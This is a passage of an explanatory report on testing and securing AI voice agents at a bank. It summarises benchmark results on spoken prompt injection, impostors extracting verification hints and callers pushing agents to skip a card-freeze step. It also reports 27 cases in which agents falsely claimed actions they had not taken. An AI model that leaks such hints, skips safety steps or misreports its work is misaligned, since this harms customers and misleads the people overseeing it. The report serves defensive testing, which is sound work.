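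They estimate the victim's cost at roughly 10 cents a minute per line. Ten lines running from six in the evening until eight in the morning would cost $840, and running them from Friday evening to Monday morning would cost $3,720. These are rough estimates, but they show why nights and weekends are attractive to attackers. During the attack, genuine customers may also find the line busy.

The practitioners recommend accepting calls only from countries where the company has customers, sending hidden numbers to voicemail, and limiting calls per number. An attacker can get around all three by displaying a series of local numbers. A bank also can't reject foreign calls, since customers whose cards are lost or stolen abroad need to get through.

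Limits that don't depend on the caller's number are more reliable. OpenAI's service ends a session after 60 minutes, and a session that long would cost $6 at the practitioners' rate, but Riley's calls should rarely need more than ten minutes. The bank could allow an unverified caller three minutes, and end a call after several exchanges in which the caller neither answers a question nor makes a new request. It also needs a cap on total spending, with an alert well below it. Once spending reaches the cap, calls should go to a keypad menu that can still freeze a card. Otherwise, an attacker could shut down the line by using up the budget.

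### What the logs have to show

Many attacks look harmless in a single call. A caller who fails verification twice and hangs up may be a forgetful customer, but 200 such calls about 200 accounts in one night are probably an attack. To notice this pattern, the bank must record the outcome of every check in a form that software can count. It must also record each call's length, cost and displayed number, and the telephone company that delivered it. Ranjan and colleagues advise keeping the detector's raw score as well as its verdict, so that investigators can find a run of calls that scored just below the threshold.

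Reconstructing an attack takes more detail. Suppose a customer complains that Riley ordered a replacement card she never requested:

| What the logs show | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The request is in the transcript but not in the recording | A recognition error or a tampered recogniser |
| A second voice makes the request in the recording | Overlapping audio, or somebody talking nearby |
| Riley ordered the card, but nobody audibly asked for it | A model error, altered audio, or an instruction in a customer record |
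| The verified caller clearly asks for the card | An impostor, or a request the customer has forgotten |

Investigators can tell these cases apart only if the bank kept a full trace of the call and the original audio, with the caller and Riley on separate tracks. They also need the customer ID attached to each tool call. A shared call number and synchronised clocks let them match the telephone company's records with the card system's.

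Developers may have to switch some of this on. OpenAI's toolkit doesn't keep audio in its local history by default, and a reply that the caller interrupts loses its final transcript. An attacker could therefore talk over Riley just after hearing an address, leaving no complete text of the reply that contained it. Recording the outgoing audio preserves what Riley said. OpenAI also offers a dashboard that can show a session's audio, tool calls and interruptions together.

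The recordings will contain addresses and card digits, so the bank should limit access to them and delete them on a fixed schedule. They should never contain PINs, which is another reason to send keypad digits straight to the checking program. Riley should have no access to the logs, because an attacker who manipulates it could otherwise read other customers' calls or erase the evidence.

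## What do published tests show about commercial voice platforms?

Outsiders can rarely inspect the access checks, filters and logs behind a commercial voice agent, so researchers mostly compare these products by talking to them. Few of these comparisons cover security. *Aegis* attacked audio models, not the platforms that businesses rent. *Voice AI benchmark experiments* (Chagam, 2026) reports 270 calls to live agents on nine platforms, including Retell and Vapi, but scores the agents on qualities such as tone, delay and turn-taking. The most detailed security results come from the two benchmarks by Meyer and colleagues, which use Riley, the bank's agent, and Rory, the electricity company's agent.

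### Eleven versions of Riley

For VAmoS Bench, published in July 2026, Meyer and colleagues built eleven versions of Riley with the same instructions and the same five tools. Two run on Pipecat and LiveKit, free frameworks that a company can host itself. Four use the commercial services Vapi, ElevenLabs, Cartesia and Retell, and four connect directly to speech-to-speech models from OpenAI and Google. The last, Nemotron, combines Pipecat with NVIDIA's models.

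For each of the 100 scenarios, the researchers filled a fresh database with invented customers and gave an AI caller a private goal. The caller could repeat a request or demand a supervisor, and it decided when to hang up, so Riley couldn't pass by stalling. Afterwards, a language model checked the words and actions recorded in the call's trace against one to three conditions that the researchers had set in advance. Riley had to meet all of them to pass.

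Each agent took 300 calls, 96 of them adversarial:

| Voice agent | All calls passed | Adversarial calls passed | Median delay before a reply | Cost per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipecat | 71.0% | 81.2% | 1.95 s | $0.045 |
| LiveKit | 70.3% | 78.1% | 2.37 s | $0.048 |
| Vapi | 69.3% | 75.0% | 2.25 s | $0.135 |
| ElevenLabs | 67.3% | 77.1% | 1.19 s | $0.114 |
| Cartesia | 67.0% | 80.2% | 2.23 s | $0.146 |
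| OpenAI Realtime | 67.0% | 69.8% | 1.53 s | $0.074 |
| Gemini 2.5 Native Audio | 64.0% | 84.4% | 15.95 s | $0.023 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 62.3% | 84.4% | 1.38 s | $0.016 |
| Retell | 61.3% | 58.3% | 5.76 s | $0.208 |
| OpenAI Realtime mini | 51.0% | 70.8% | 1.79 s | $0.032 |
| Nemotron | 43.0% | 47.9% | 2.12 s | Not comparable |

The agents that completed the most calls did not always handle attackers best. Both Gemini agents rank in the lower half overall but tie for first place on adversarial calls. The language model alone doesn't explain the differences, because the first five agents and Retell all used GPT-4.1 mini and their adversarial results range from 58.3 to 81.2 per cent. Retell's low score may be partly due to poor conversation, since it interrupted callers 126 times per 100 calls.

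Across all eleven, agents passed 73.4 per cent of adversarial calls but only 52.2 per cent of complex ones, where an honest customer needed several things done in order. The right response to an attacker is often to do nothing, which even an agent that is bad at using its tools can manage, so the higher pass rate is not evidence that attackers are easier to deal with than customers.

### Refusing an impostor but giving hints

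Meyer and colleagues give separate results for seven of the adversarial scenarios, each with 33 calls:

| What the caller tried | Calls passed |
|---|---|
| Getting past the identity check with a story about a branch manager | 33 |
| Applying pressure as a supposed bank employee | 32 |
| Spoken prompt injection | 32 |
| Claiming to have passed the check already | 29 |
| Asking which detail was wrong | 13 |
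| Failing the check repeatedly | 11 |
| Probing for the name or address on file | 11 |

Agents passed 95 per cent of the calls in the first four rows and 35 per cent of those in the last three. They seldom let impostors through but often helped them prepare a better attempt.

Suppose an impostor has the last four digits of a card from a discarded receipt, and has narrowed the owner down to ten possible names and ten possible addresses, which makes 100 combinations. If Riley says only that the details don't match, the impostor needs about 50 attempts on average. If Riley says which detail was wrong, the impostor can rule out names and addresses separately, and needs about seven attempts on average and at most ten. With three attempts, the chance of getting in rises from 3 to 9 per cent, and the hints are still useful on the next call. A separate check that returns only pass or fail would prevent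 these hints.

The prompt injection attack did not succeed in any graded call, which is encouraging, but it could still work about 9 per cent of the time. Every call also used the same scenario, and a tester who tried dozens of wordings might find one that works. Readers can't rank the vendors from these counts, because each agent faced each scenario only three times. An agent that passed all three calls could still fail as many as 63 per cent of such calls.

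Callers could also push Riley into skipping a safety step. Riley's rules require it to offer a freeze on a lost or stolen card before replacing it, since a thief can keep spending on an active card. Agents passed 1 of 33 calls when the caller demanded a replacement without the freeze, and 13 of 33 when an impatient caller tried to skip the offer. The bank could enforce the order in code by having the card system reject replacement requests until the customer has accepted or declined a freeze.

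Agents' false claims about what they have done seem to be less common. In a conservative review of 1,290 failed conditions, Meyer and colleagues found 27 clear cases in which an agent's statement contradicted the record or had no support in it. The cases involved ten of the eleven agents, so the problem isn't limited to one vendor. In one case, an agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement and ordered a new card, but it had only placed the order.

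### Fourteen versions of Rory

Meyer and colleagues made the calls harder in VAmoS Energy, their September 2026 benchmark. Callers make two to four requests each, such as asking for their balance and then switching to paperless billing. Half of the callers are angry, and three quarters speak over street noise, café chatter or a television. Fourteen systems took 4,200 calls in total, and the researchers excluded 402 because of faults in the benchmark. The best system, Grok Voice, completed 44.7 per cent of its remaining calls.

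Six systems appear in both benchmarks with the same main model:

| System | Riley, card support | Rory, electricity bills |
|---|---|---|
| Pipecat | 71.0% | 17.3% |
| LiveKit | 70.3% | 29.4% |
| Vapi | 69.3% | 20.5% |
| ElevenLabs | 67.3% | 36.4% |
| OpenAI Realtime | 67.0% | 33.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 62.3% | 25.6% |

Pipecat went from first place to last. Much of the overall drop in scores was deliberate, because the researchers chose combinations of requests that a trial agent had tended to fail. The change in ranking matters more to a buyer, because a platform that does well on one company's calls may do badly on another's. Meyer and colleagues also wrote the code that connected each system, so their mistakes could have lowered a system's score.

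Agents completed only 8.6 per cent of calls with a television on, compared with 38.7 per cent in quiet conditions, 41.4 per cent with street noise and 27.4 per cent with café chatter. Some agents mistook the broadcast for the caller's voice and answered it. It was an ordinary technology news show, but an agent that answers a newsreader might also obey an instruction that someone plays in the background. Better audio settings might help, since the researchers had switched off noise reduction for at least two of the suppliers.

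Agents completed similar shares of calls from angry and calm callers (30.4 and 27.8 per cent), though the two groups had different tasks. They transferred 7.6 per cent of angry callers to a human, compared with 4.1 per cent of calm ones, even though no task needed a transfer and the angry callers had no instruction to ask for one. An impostor who would rather deal with a human could exploit this by acting angry.

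Agents respected Rory's verification gate on 99.0 per cent of calls, while the figure for Riley's last three scenarios was 35 per cent. This difference does not show that the gate works better, because Riley's callers in those scenarios were trying to get hints while Rory's were ordinary customers, and the tools, systems and pass conditions also differed. A fair test would put Riley's impostors through Rory's gate. The stronger argument for the gate is that it never reveals to Rory which detail was wrong, although Meyer and colleagues note that the model could still invent an answer.

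Code can also be too lenient. Rory's verification tool accepts names that sound alike, using Soundex, an algorithm that keeps a name's first letter and ignores some differences in spelling. In 1,027 of the 4,200 calls, the caller passed verification only because of this. It helps honest customers when the speech recogniser misspells their names, but it also lets an impostor pass with an approximate name if they have the account number and one further detail, such as a postal code.

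### How reliable are the two benchmarks?

Both benchmarks rely on an AI judge. VAmoS Bench has no human-graded calls to check its judge against. For VAmoS Energy, the researchers compared a language model's verdicts with those of ordinary code on 744 checks, and the two agreed on 99.1 per cent. Both made mistakes, so agreement doesn't prove that either was right. The researchers then audited suspicious-looking calls, and nearly all the errors they found were calls that the judge had wrongly failed.

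The simulated callers caused more problems than the judge. Some skipped a request or hung up when they should have waited. This affected Vapi most, because callers hung up in response to the phrases it used to fill silence while a tool was running. Removing 85 such calls, along with five others, raised Vapi's completion rate from 14.7 to 20.5 per cent. The exclusion seems reasonable, although some real customers also hang up.

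All the authors work for Veris AI, which developed and runs the simulation platform and benefits if buyers decide that voice agents need simulated testing. Vapi gave them feedback on the agent's configuration for VAmoS Bench, but they say the design and conclusions are their own. They have published the code for both Riley and Rory, so a vendor can check how they set up its product.

### Flaws that a phone call won't reveal

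Voice platforms also have the developer accounts, servers and permissions of ordinary software, which callers never see. *Rogue Agent* (July 2026), a report by the security software vendor Varonis, describes a serious flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building chatbots and voice agents.

Developers can add short Python programs, called Code Blocks, to a Dialogflow CX agent, for example to check a number that a customer gives. Google ran the Code Blocks for all the agents in a project in one shared environment, which also contained the file that launched them. Any Code Block could overwrite this file, so somebody with permission to edit a single agent could replace the launcher for every agent in the project that used Code Blocks. The replacement could copy conversations to an outside server or make an agent ask customers to re-enter their passwords.

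The attacker could then restore the original Code Block, so the developer's console looked normal while the altered launcher kept running. Google's logs did not record the change. Varonis also found that the environment could send data to any internet address, even if the customer had set up Google's controls to prevent this. The environment could also obtain a credential for one of Google's own accounts, though that account had few permissions.

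None of this involved the language model, so a tester could have called such an agent for weeks without finding the flaw. An outside caller couldn't have exploited it either, because the attacker would have to be an insider or have taken over a developer's account (The Hacker News, 2026).

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and completed it in June. It did not assign a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software flaw, so a buyer searching for one would have found nothing. A Google spokesperson says in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) that the company has fully mitigated the problem, knows of no harm to customers and requires no action from them. Varonis still advises customers to review past changes to their agents, and says that Google recommends this too. The review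 is worth doing because an attack that left so few traces could have gone unnoticed.

Dialogflow CX has had similar flaws before. *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how a developer with permission to edit an agent's webhooks (its connections to outside software) could gain powers over the whole project. Google fixed that in February 2025. *CVE-2026-4764 Detail*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a missing permission check that could let some users take over a project by importing a malicious workflow. Google patched it in March 2026. Because both flaws turned limited rights into much wider ones, a bank should be as careful about who can edit an agent as about who can administer its servers, and should keep its most sensitive agents in a project of their own.

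A voice platform can score well on test calls and still run on insecure software. GCVE's *CVE-2025-62373* (2026) describes a flaw in Pipecat, the framework that came first in VAmoS Bench. One component unpacked incoming data in a format that can contain program code, so an outsider who connected to it could run commands on the server. The component was optional and undocumented, which probably limited the damage, and the developers have since deprecated it.

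### The CERT note on Retell AI

In November 2025, the CERT Coordination Center, a US government-funded group at Carnegie Mellon University that publicises software flaws, issued a warning about Retell AI. According to *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency* (Kriplani, 2025), Retell's service gives voice agents too much freedom and too few guardrails, so an attacker with little skill could use it to make large numbers of convincing phishing calls.

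The attacker here is Retell's own customer, who writes the system prompt and decides whom to call, rather than an impostor who phones Riley. In the machine-readable version of the note, Kriplani traces the problem to system prompts that Retell doesn't validate. The note contains no test results and is weak evidence about whether a stranger could manipulate an honest company's agent on Retell.

CERT contacted Retell in August 2025 and four other voice companies (Bland, Lindy, Synthflow and Vapi) in September. It had received no statement from any of them when it published the note. It lists all five as "unknown", which does not establish whether they have the weakness.

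Retell added protections about eleven weeks later. Retell AI's *Agent Guardrails, Webhook Testing, Auto-Failover, Billing Transparency & more* (2026) announces filters for harmful speech and for attempts to extract the prompt or trigger unauthorised tool calls, without mentioning CERT. Customers on any plan can switch the filters on for each agent. This helps honest companies, but a fraudster who sets up a phishing agent can leave them off. To stop the misuse that Kriplani describes, Retell would have to check its customers and watch for suspicious call patterns, regardless of the customers' settings.

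According to Retell AI's *Guardrails* documentation, the filters also check the agent's speech for only nine topics, such as harassment, gambling and professional advice, and the caller's speech for attempts to manipulate the agent. They add about 50 milliseconds of delay. None of the nine topics covers a customer's private details, so Riley could probably still say which part of an address was wrong. When a filter catches something, it replaces the message with a stock phrase and the call continues, so an attacker can keep trying unless the operator adds a limit.

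### Ratings based on documents

The security company Adversa AI rates agents without calling them. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* explains the method behind its AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ). AI software gathers a product's documentation, its published flaws and independent research, then scores the product in its default configuration. People review flagged results and approve the final list. Adversa combines three numbers:

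AIRQ score = *B* × (*A* × *D*/7 + 5) / (*A* + 5)

*A* is the attack surface, or how exposed the agent is, from 1 to 10. *B* is the blast radius, or how much damage the agent could do under an attacker's control, also from 1 to 10. *D* is the strength of the agent's defences, from 0 to 15. Adversa AI's *Vapi Agent Security Risks* gives Vapi 4.8 for *A*, 2.63 for *B* and 2 for *D*, for an overall score of 1.71. Higher overall scores are better, and Adversa labels anything below 3 a critical risk.

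The formula scores voice agents oddly because *B* multiplies everything else, so an agent that could do more damage gets a higher score if its exposure and defences are the same. Adversa intends this to reward useful powers that come with matching protection. But even with full marks for defence, and nothing else changed, Vapi would score only 4.10, which Adversa still calls medium risk. A buyer will learn more from the three separate numbers than from the combined score.

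Vapi's blast radius score is low mainly because its agents can't open files, control a computer or change servers. At a bank, the damage would come from the bank's own tools, which can disclose an address or send out a card, and Adversa can't score tools it has never seen. Vapi's attack surface score is also partly a default value. Its individual factors come to about 3.6, but Adversa assigns at least 4.8 to any agent that reads outsiders' input, has access to private data and can send information out. Adversa AI's *The AI risk quadrant for agents* reports that 98 per cent of the agents it rated meet all three conditions, so this minimum does little to distinguish products.

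Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* states that a rating is not a penetration test, a certification or a substitute for the buyer's own evaluation. Adversa has low confidence in its scores for input and output guardrails because it often has to infer them or rely on the vendor's claims.

The ratings are most useful as a list of protections that are off by default. Vapi offers a prompt injection filter and rules that can block a tool call, but Adversa gives it no points for either because customers have to turn them on. The score fairly describes what a careless customer gets, but it would be the same for a bank that had turned on every protection.

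## How can a buyer use a vulnerable target to judge a vendor?

Suppose Riley's bank is considering replacing Riley with a voice agent from an outside vendor, and the vendor reports that all 500 simulated attacks on the agent failed. The agent may be secure, but it's also possible that the attacks were weak, the test harness transcribed the replies incorrectly, or the agent had no customer data to steal. The bank can check whether a clean result means anything by running the same test on systems whose flaws it already knows.

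As in the rehearsal before a penetration test, the buyer needs a vulnerable build and a hardened build of the same agent. The vendor's test should find a planted flaw in every scenario on the vulnerable build and no flaws on the hardened one.

### Misses and false alarms

Makers of ordinary security scanners already work this way. OWASP's Benchmark is a web application with 2,740 test cases. Some have an exploitable flaw, and others only look as if they do. A scanner's score is its hit rate (the share of real flaws it reports) minus its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases it reports), so a scanner that flags every case or none scores zero.

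*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) uses 26 deliberately vulnerable applications with 676 flaws and 120 traps, which are pieces of safe code that look vulnerable. In one trap, a login function passes the user's text to a database library, which looks like SQL injection but is safe because the library uses a parameterised query. A hardened voice agent should have traps too. For example, it might say "I can't confirm the address on file", which a harness that only matches keywords could mark as a leak because it contains the word "address".

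A clean result is stronger evidence that an agent is secure when the test has a high hit rate. If the vendor's agent has four flaws, a test that finds a quarter of such flaws will miss all four about 32 per cent of the time, while one that finds 85 per cent will miss all four about once in 2,000 tries.

Some tests in commercial use catch very few defects. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 defects in them. In a later analysis of 220 conversations, the AI judge had noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate did not use these notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. Running the gate once on a vulnerable build would have exposed this flaw.

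*Testing the Testers* (Andrés, Fedorov and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial platforms for testing voice agents, using human judgements of 60 conversations. The test agent answered questions about loans. By the paper's figures, the best platform missed about 8 per cent of problems and the worst nearly 40 per cent. Several of the researchers work for Evalion, the platform that came first, and the test covered qualities such as repetition and customer satisfaction, not security. Still, a buyer can't interpret a platform's results without knowing how many problems it misses.

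### The procedure

The bank should start from its own risks. *AI red teaming design threat models and tools*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank choosing whether to test its building's locks or whether its staff can be fooled. Lockpicks are useful for the first test but may make staff suspicious in the second. If a bank mainly fears that its agent will send replacement cards to strangers, it will learn little from a test suite full of attempts to make the agent swear. Its own fraud cases and the agent's list of tools are better sources of scenarios.

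Next, the bank builds the two references. It could take some of the flaws from VoiceGoat, and it could also start from the published code for Riley and Rory. Each vulnerable scenario should differ from its hardened version only in the planted flaw, so that a difference in results has one likely cause.

The flaws should also be in different places, such as the system prompt, a tool's code and a customer record. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) implanted hidden behaviours in 56 language models and found that the method of implanting them greatly affected how often audits succeeded. A suite tested only on flaws in system prompts may do badly on flaws in code.

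The bank then runs the same scenarios on both builds, with the same number of calls for each. This number affects the false-alarm rate as well as the hit rate. Suppose a scenario takes 59 calls and counts as flagged if any of them raises an alarm. A harness that wrongly flags one call in 100 would flag about 45 per cent of the scenarios on the hardened build. Keeping that figure near 10 per cent requires a harness that wrongly flags no more than about one call in 500.

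Running 20 scenarios on the two references and the vendor's agent would take 3,540 calls. These would total 236 hours of conversation and cost $2,832 at the illustrative price used earlier for test calls. A bank can save money by making fewer calls in low-risk scenarios, as long as it makes the same cut on all three systems.

The bank needs the vendor's written permission before it calls the vendor's agent, and the vendor may need permission from its own suppliers. The agreement should specify who may see the results. OWASP warns that commercial scanner licences often forbid users to publish the scanners' Benchmark scores, and a voice vendor may want a similar restriction. The bank should at least keep the right to show the results to its regulator, its auditors and the testers it hires.

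The vendor then sets up a trial deployment with the bank's tools and invented customers. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to use the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production, and to send attacks through the production filters. It also recommends first checking that the controls work in normal conditions, so the trial should start with ordinary customer calls.

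If the vendor relies heavily on guardrails, the bank can ask for a second run without them. CSET suggests this comparison for any test meant to judge a model's guardrails. If the attacks fail either way, something other than the guardrails is stopping them. If many succeed once the guardrails are off, the agent depends on filters that an attacker may learn to evade.

A person has to check the alarms by hand. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) notes that web scanners generally produce many false positives and that sorting through them is the most expensive part of the work. For a voice agent, the checker compares the recording of each flagged phone call with the agent's tool calls, and does the same for a sample of unflagged phone calls. Ideally, the checker doesn't know whether a recording comes from the vendor or from one of the references.

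The bank should repeat the whole set after any change to the vendor's model, system prompt, tools or speech software, because fixed defects can return. In a later batch of the coffee agent's conversations, reviewers found several defects that the developers had already fixed. If the harness changes, for example through an update to its speech recogniser, the bank also has to rerun the references, because the old error rates may no longer apply.

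### An example with invented figures

These results are invented, but the size of the test is realistic for a first trial:

| System | Scenarios with a flaw | Scenarios the suite flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable build | 20 of 20 | 17 |
| Hardened build | 0 of 20 | 2 |
| Vendor's trial agent | Unknown | 3 of 20 |

The suite's hit rate is 0.85 (17/20), and its false-alarm rate is 0.10 (2/20). It flagged 0.15 of the vendor's scenarios, but some of those alarms may be false, and it may have missed some flaws.

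Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a solution in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains it with data from East Africa. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3 per cent) tested positive. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4 per cent.

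To derive the formula, let *p* be the share of the vendor's scenarios that really have a flaw, *h* the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *r* the share that the suite flags. Alarms come from flawed scenarios that the suite catches and from sound ones that it flags by mistake:

*r* = *hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

The numerator removes the alarms that the suite would raise even if the agent had no flaws. The denominator then scales up the remainder to allow for the flaws it missed. For the vendor, the estimate is

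*p* = (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10) = 0.067

or about 7 per cent, which is 1.3 of the 20 scenarios. Working backwards, the suite would catch about 1.1 of those 1.3 and wrongly flag about 1.9 of the other 18.7, which makes three alarms.

The result is a count of flawed scenarios, and a single mistake, such as putting the customer's address into the prompt before verification, could set off alarms in several of them.

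### How rough is the estimate?

With samples this small, the estimate is very uncertain. If the vendor's agent had no flaws, the suite would still raise three or more alarms about 32 per cent of the time. One fewer alarm would have cut the estimate to zero, and one more would have doubled it to 13 per cent.

Edwards and colleagues' formula, which allows for uncertainty in all three measured rates, gives a standard error of 13.5 percentage points, twice the estimate. The simplest way to get a confidence interval from this is unreliable, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a version adjusted for small samples. It gives a 95 per cent interval from zero to about 38 per cent, so the agent could have anywhere from zero to seven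 flawed scenarios. Even with 200 cases on each system and the same rates, the interval would run from zero to about 15 per cent.

A bank that can afford more testing should pay for more scenarios for the vendor first, then more hardened cases. Additional planted flaws would hardly narrow the interval here. Most of the vendor's scenarios are probably sound, so the main uncertainty about the suite is how often it flags a sound scenario. Lee and colleagues propose a method for dividing the cases this way after a small pilot.

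A poor suite makes the correction almost useless. If the suite found 6 of the 20 planted flaws and raised 4 false alarms, the denominator would be only 0.10, and one more alarm at the vendor would move the estimate by 50 percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this instability. The bank should improve such a suite before using it to test anyone.

The formula can also give an impossible answer, such as −13 per cent when the suite raises no alarms at the vendor. Luck could explain this, because a suite with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate raises no alarms on 20 sound scenarios about 12 per cent of the time. But the error rates may also be different on the vendor's agent, perhaps because the harness can't process its voice. The bank should listen to some of the calls before it treats the lack of alarms as evidence that the agent is sound.

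The figures above assume that the 85 per cent hit rate on planted flaws also holds for real ones, which is risky because real flaws tend to be harder to find. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) tested eight fuzzers, which are programs that try to crash other software with altered inputs. In the 16 programs with listed results, the fuzzers together found 828 of 978 planted bugs, also 85 per cent. They found none of the 50 known real bugs in the same programs, despite more than 80 years of processor time. The planted bugs tended to be close to the code that ordinary inputs reach.

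Those were memory errors in conventional software, so the gap for voice agents may be much smaller. But if the suite finds the vendor's real flaws only half as often as planted ones, the estimate rises from 7 to 15 per cent, or about three scenarios. The bank can reduce this gap by planting some flaws that appear only after an unusual sequence of requests, such as a change of card after the caller has confirmed a freeze. The coffee agent's judge was much worse at catching defects that depended on earlier turns than those visible in a single reply.

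The correction works even though half the reference cases have flaws and probably few of the vendor's scenarios do, as long as the suite detects flaws and raises false alarms at the same rates on both. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) checks this assumption before it applies the correction. In one comparison of two test conditions, the correction reduced an apparent difference of 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which is too wide to support a conclusion.

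The bank should therefore use the estimate to decide how thoroughly to investigate, not to choose between two vendors with estimates of 7 and 13 per cent. With only three alarms, a person can check each one. If one shows Riley's replacement sending a card to a stranger, the bank has found a serious flaw regardless of the estimate. The reference results still matter after the check because they indicate how many flaws the suite may have missed.

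### Low bars, public scenarios and sales demos

Outperforming an agent built to fail is a poor reason to buy a product, because any competent product will do it. The bank should use the vulnerable build to check that the test works, and set the pass mark separately, according to the harm each attack could do. It might allow an occasional hint about the agent's instructions but no confirmed card order for an unverified caller. To compare the vendor with something, the bank should use the hardened build, which shows what a careful developer can achieve with the same tools.

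Vendors can also prepare for public scenarios. Fluid Attacks' *OWASP Benchmark results* and a Datadog announcement both report perfect scores on OWASP's public test cases. Those scores don't show that either company tuned its scanner to the test, but a buyer can't use a test to choose between products that all get full marks. OWASP also cautions that most of its cases are much simpler than real applications.

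The bank can write its own scenarios and keep them private. It might use 20 public scenarios early in the trial and hold back 20 private ones until the vendor has finished its changes. If the vendor then passes 19 of the public scenarios but only 12 of the private ones, it has probably prepared for the public set, unless the private ones are harder. The bank can check their relative difficulty by comparing the two sets on the hardened build.

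The vendor's logs record every test call, including the bank's private scenarios, so the bank needs new ones for each major retest. Rewording the old scenarios is often enough to find out whether the vendor moved a check into code or only taught the model to recognise particular sentences.

A sales demo may use a stronger model than the deployed agent, with fewer tools and nobody else on the line. The bank should record the trial agent's configuration, including the model version, system prompt, tools and guardrail settings, and require the vendor to confirm in writing that the deployed agent will match it. After deployment, the bank can repeat the most important scenarios on the live line with test accounts. If the results differ by more than chance would produce, the vendor has to explain why.

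None of this can prove that the agent has no flaws. CSET points out that red-teaming can show that a weakness exists but not that there are none, and that its results describe the system only at the time of the test.

### Evidence that phone calls can't supply

A caller can't see who else uses the vendor's servers or what its last testers found. The bank has to ask for this information, and put the continuing obligations in the contract:

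| Subject | What the bank should get | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Last penetration test | The date, the scope, the testers' names and at least a summary of the report | The test covered the company's website but not the voice agent |
| Open findings | Every unrepaired flaw, its severity and a repair date | "None", with no report to support it |
| Tenant separation | Results of a test that tried to reach one customer's data from another's account | The system prompt tells the model to keep customers apart |
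| Subcontractors | Every company that handles audio, transcripts or account data | A list without the model provider |
| Log access | Audio, transcripts, tool calls and their results, in a form the bank can export | Transcripts only |
| Model changes | Written notice before the vendor changes the model, system prompt or speech software | The vendor's own supplier changes the model without telling it |
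| Retesting | Permission to repeat the agreed tests after every change and repair | The bank has to negotiate again each time |

The scope of the last test often matters more than its date. A recent test that left out tool calls is little use to a bank whose main concern is how the system issues replacement cards. The bank should also ask whether the testers had source code and developer accounts, because testers can't detect some of the worst flaws in voice platforms, such as the shared environment in Google's Dialogflow CX, over the phone.

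To test tenant separation, the vendor can create two test tenants with invented customers, and testers can try to reach one tenant's data from the other. The bank shouldn't try to reach another company's real data. OWASP AI Exchange recommends bypassing the model and querying the document index directly with each tenant's credentials. If the index returns the other tenant's text, it fails the test, even if the model wouldn't have shown that text to the user. OWASP AI Exchange also advises testers to check that a manipulated agent can't suppress or alter its own logs.

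Cardinale (2026) asks of every control whether it would still work if the language model were fully compromised. This is also a good question for a buyer to ask a vendor. A vendor with access checks in its tools can demonstrate the answer by sending a forbidden request directly to a tool and showing that the tool refuses it. If the vendor instead describes its system prompt, the answer is effectively no, because a compromised model can ignore the prompt.

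The notice period for changes has to be long enough for the bank to run its tests, and two weeks is probably enough for 20 scenarios. The vendor will reasonably want an exception for urgent security fixes, which the bank can test immediately afterwards. The contract should also say what happens if the agent fails a retest, because the right to retest doesn't by itself give the bank a remedy. The bank could keep the previous version, switch off the affected tool until the vendor repairs it, or end the contract without a penalty.

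### Choosing the testers

A bank without its own security testers will have to hire some, and it needs to check them too. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* is a guide to choosing testing firms and automated tools. It covers both simple chatbots and tool-using agents.

According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (February 2026), the guide's good signs include attacks over many turns that the provider can reproduce, tests built for the client that find something new, and human checks of serious findings. Bad signs include stock jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that the provider presents as its own work, and promises of one-click testing or complete coverage. A provider that examines only the model's text output and ignores its tool calls would miss the attacks that matter most to Riley's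 bank.

The guide also tells buyers to be wary of scores whose calculation the provider won't explain. More useful measures include the share of tool calls that were unsafe and how often attacks got past a guardrail. Buyers should also ask how long the provider keeps their data and whether it shares any of it with outside model companies.

These criteria help the bank draw up a shortlist, but the two reference builds test vendors more directly. The bank can give each candidate both builds without saying which is which, then count the planted flaws each one finds and the false alarms it raises. Automated tools need this check as much as human testers do. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) found that Garak, a free tool for attacking language models, had an error rate of up to 37 per cent in recognising successful attacks. That figure is old, but a buyer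 can measure the current version the same way.

The bank should decide in advance how to weigh misses against false alarms, because the weighting can change the winner. When Pellew and Raza weighted the share of flaws found nine times as heavily as the accuracy of the alarms, the scanner from Kolega.Dev scored 73.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 51.7. With equal weights, Sonnet led 60.9 to 52.4. Pellew and Raza, who disclose that they work for Kolega.Dev, prefer the first weighting. They have published their data, so buyers can recalculate the ranking. For a bank, missing a flaw that lets someone into a stranger's account probably does far more harm than spending an hour on a false alarm.

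Candidates should also describe real flaws they have found for clients, without naming the clients. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) reviewed 246 tools that look for security flaws in source code. Nearly all evaluations of the tools used custom benchmarks, and only 11.8 per cent of the tools were claimed to have found at least one exploitable flaw.

### Laws that require penetration tests

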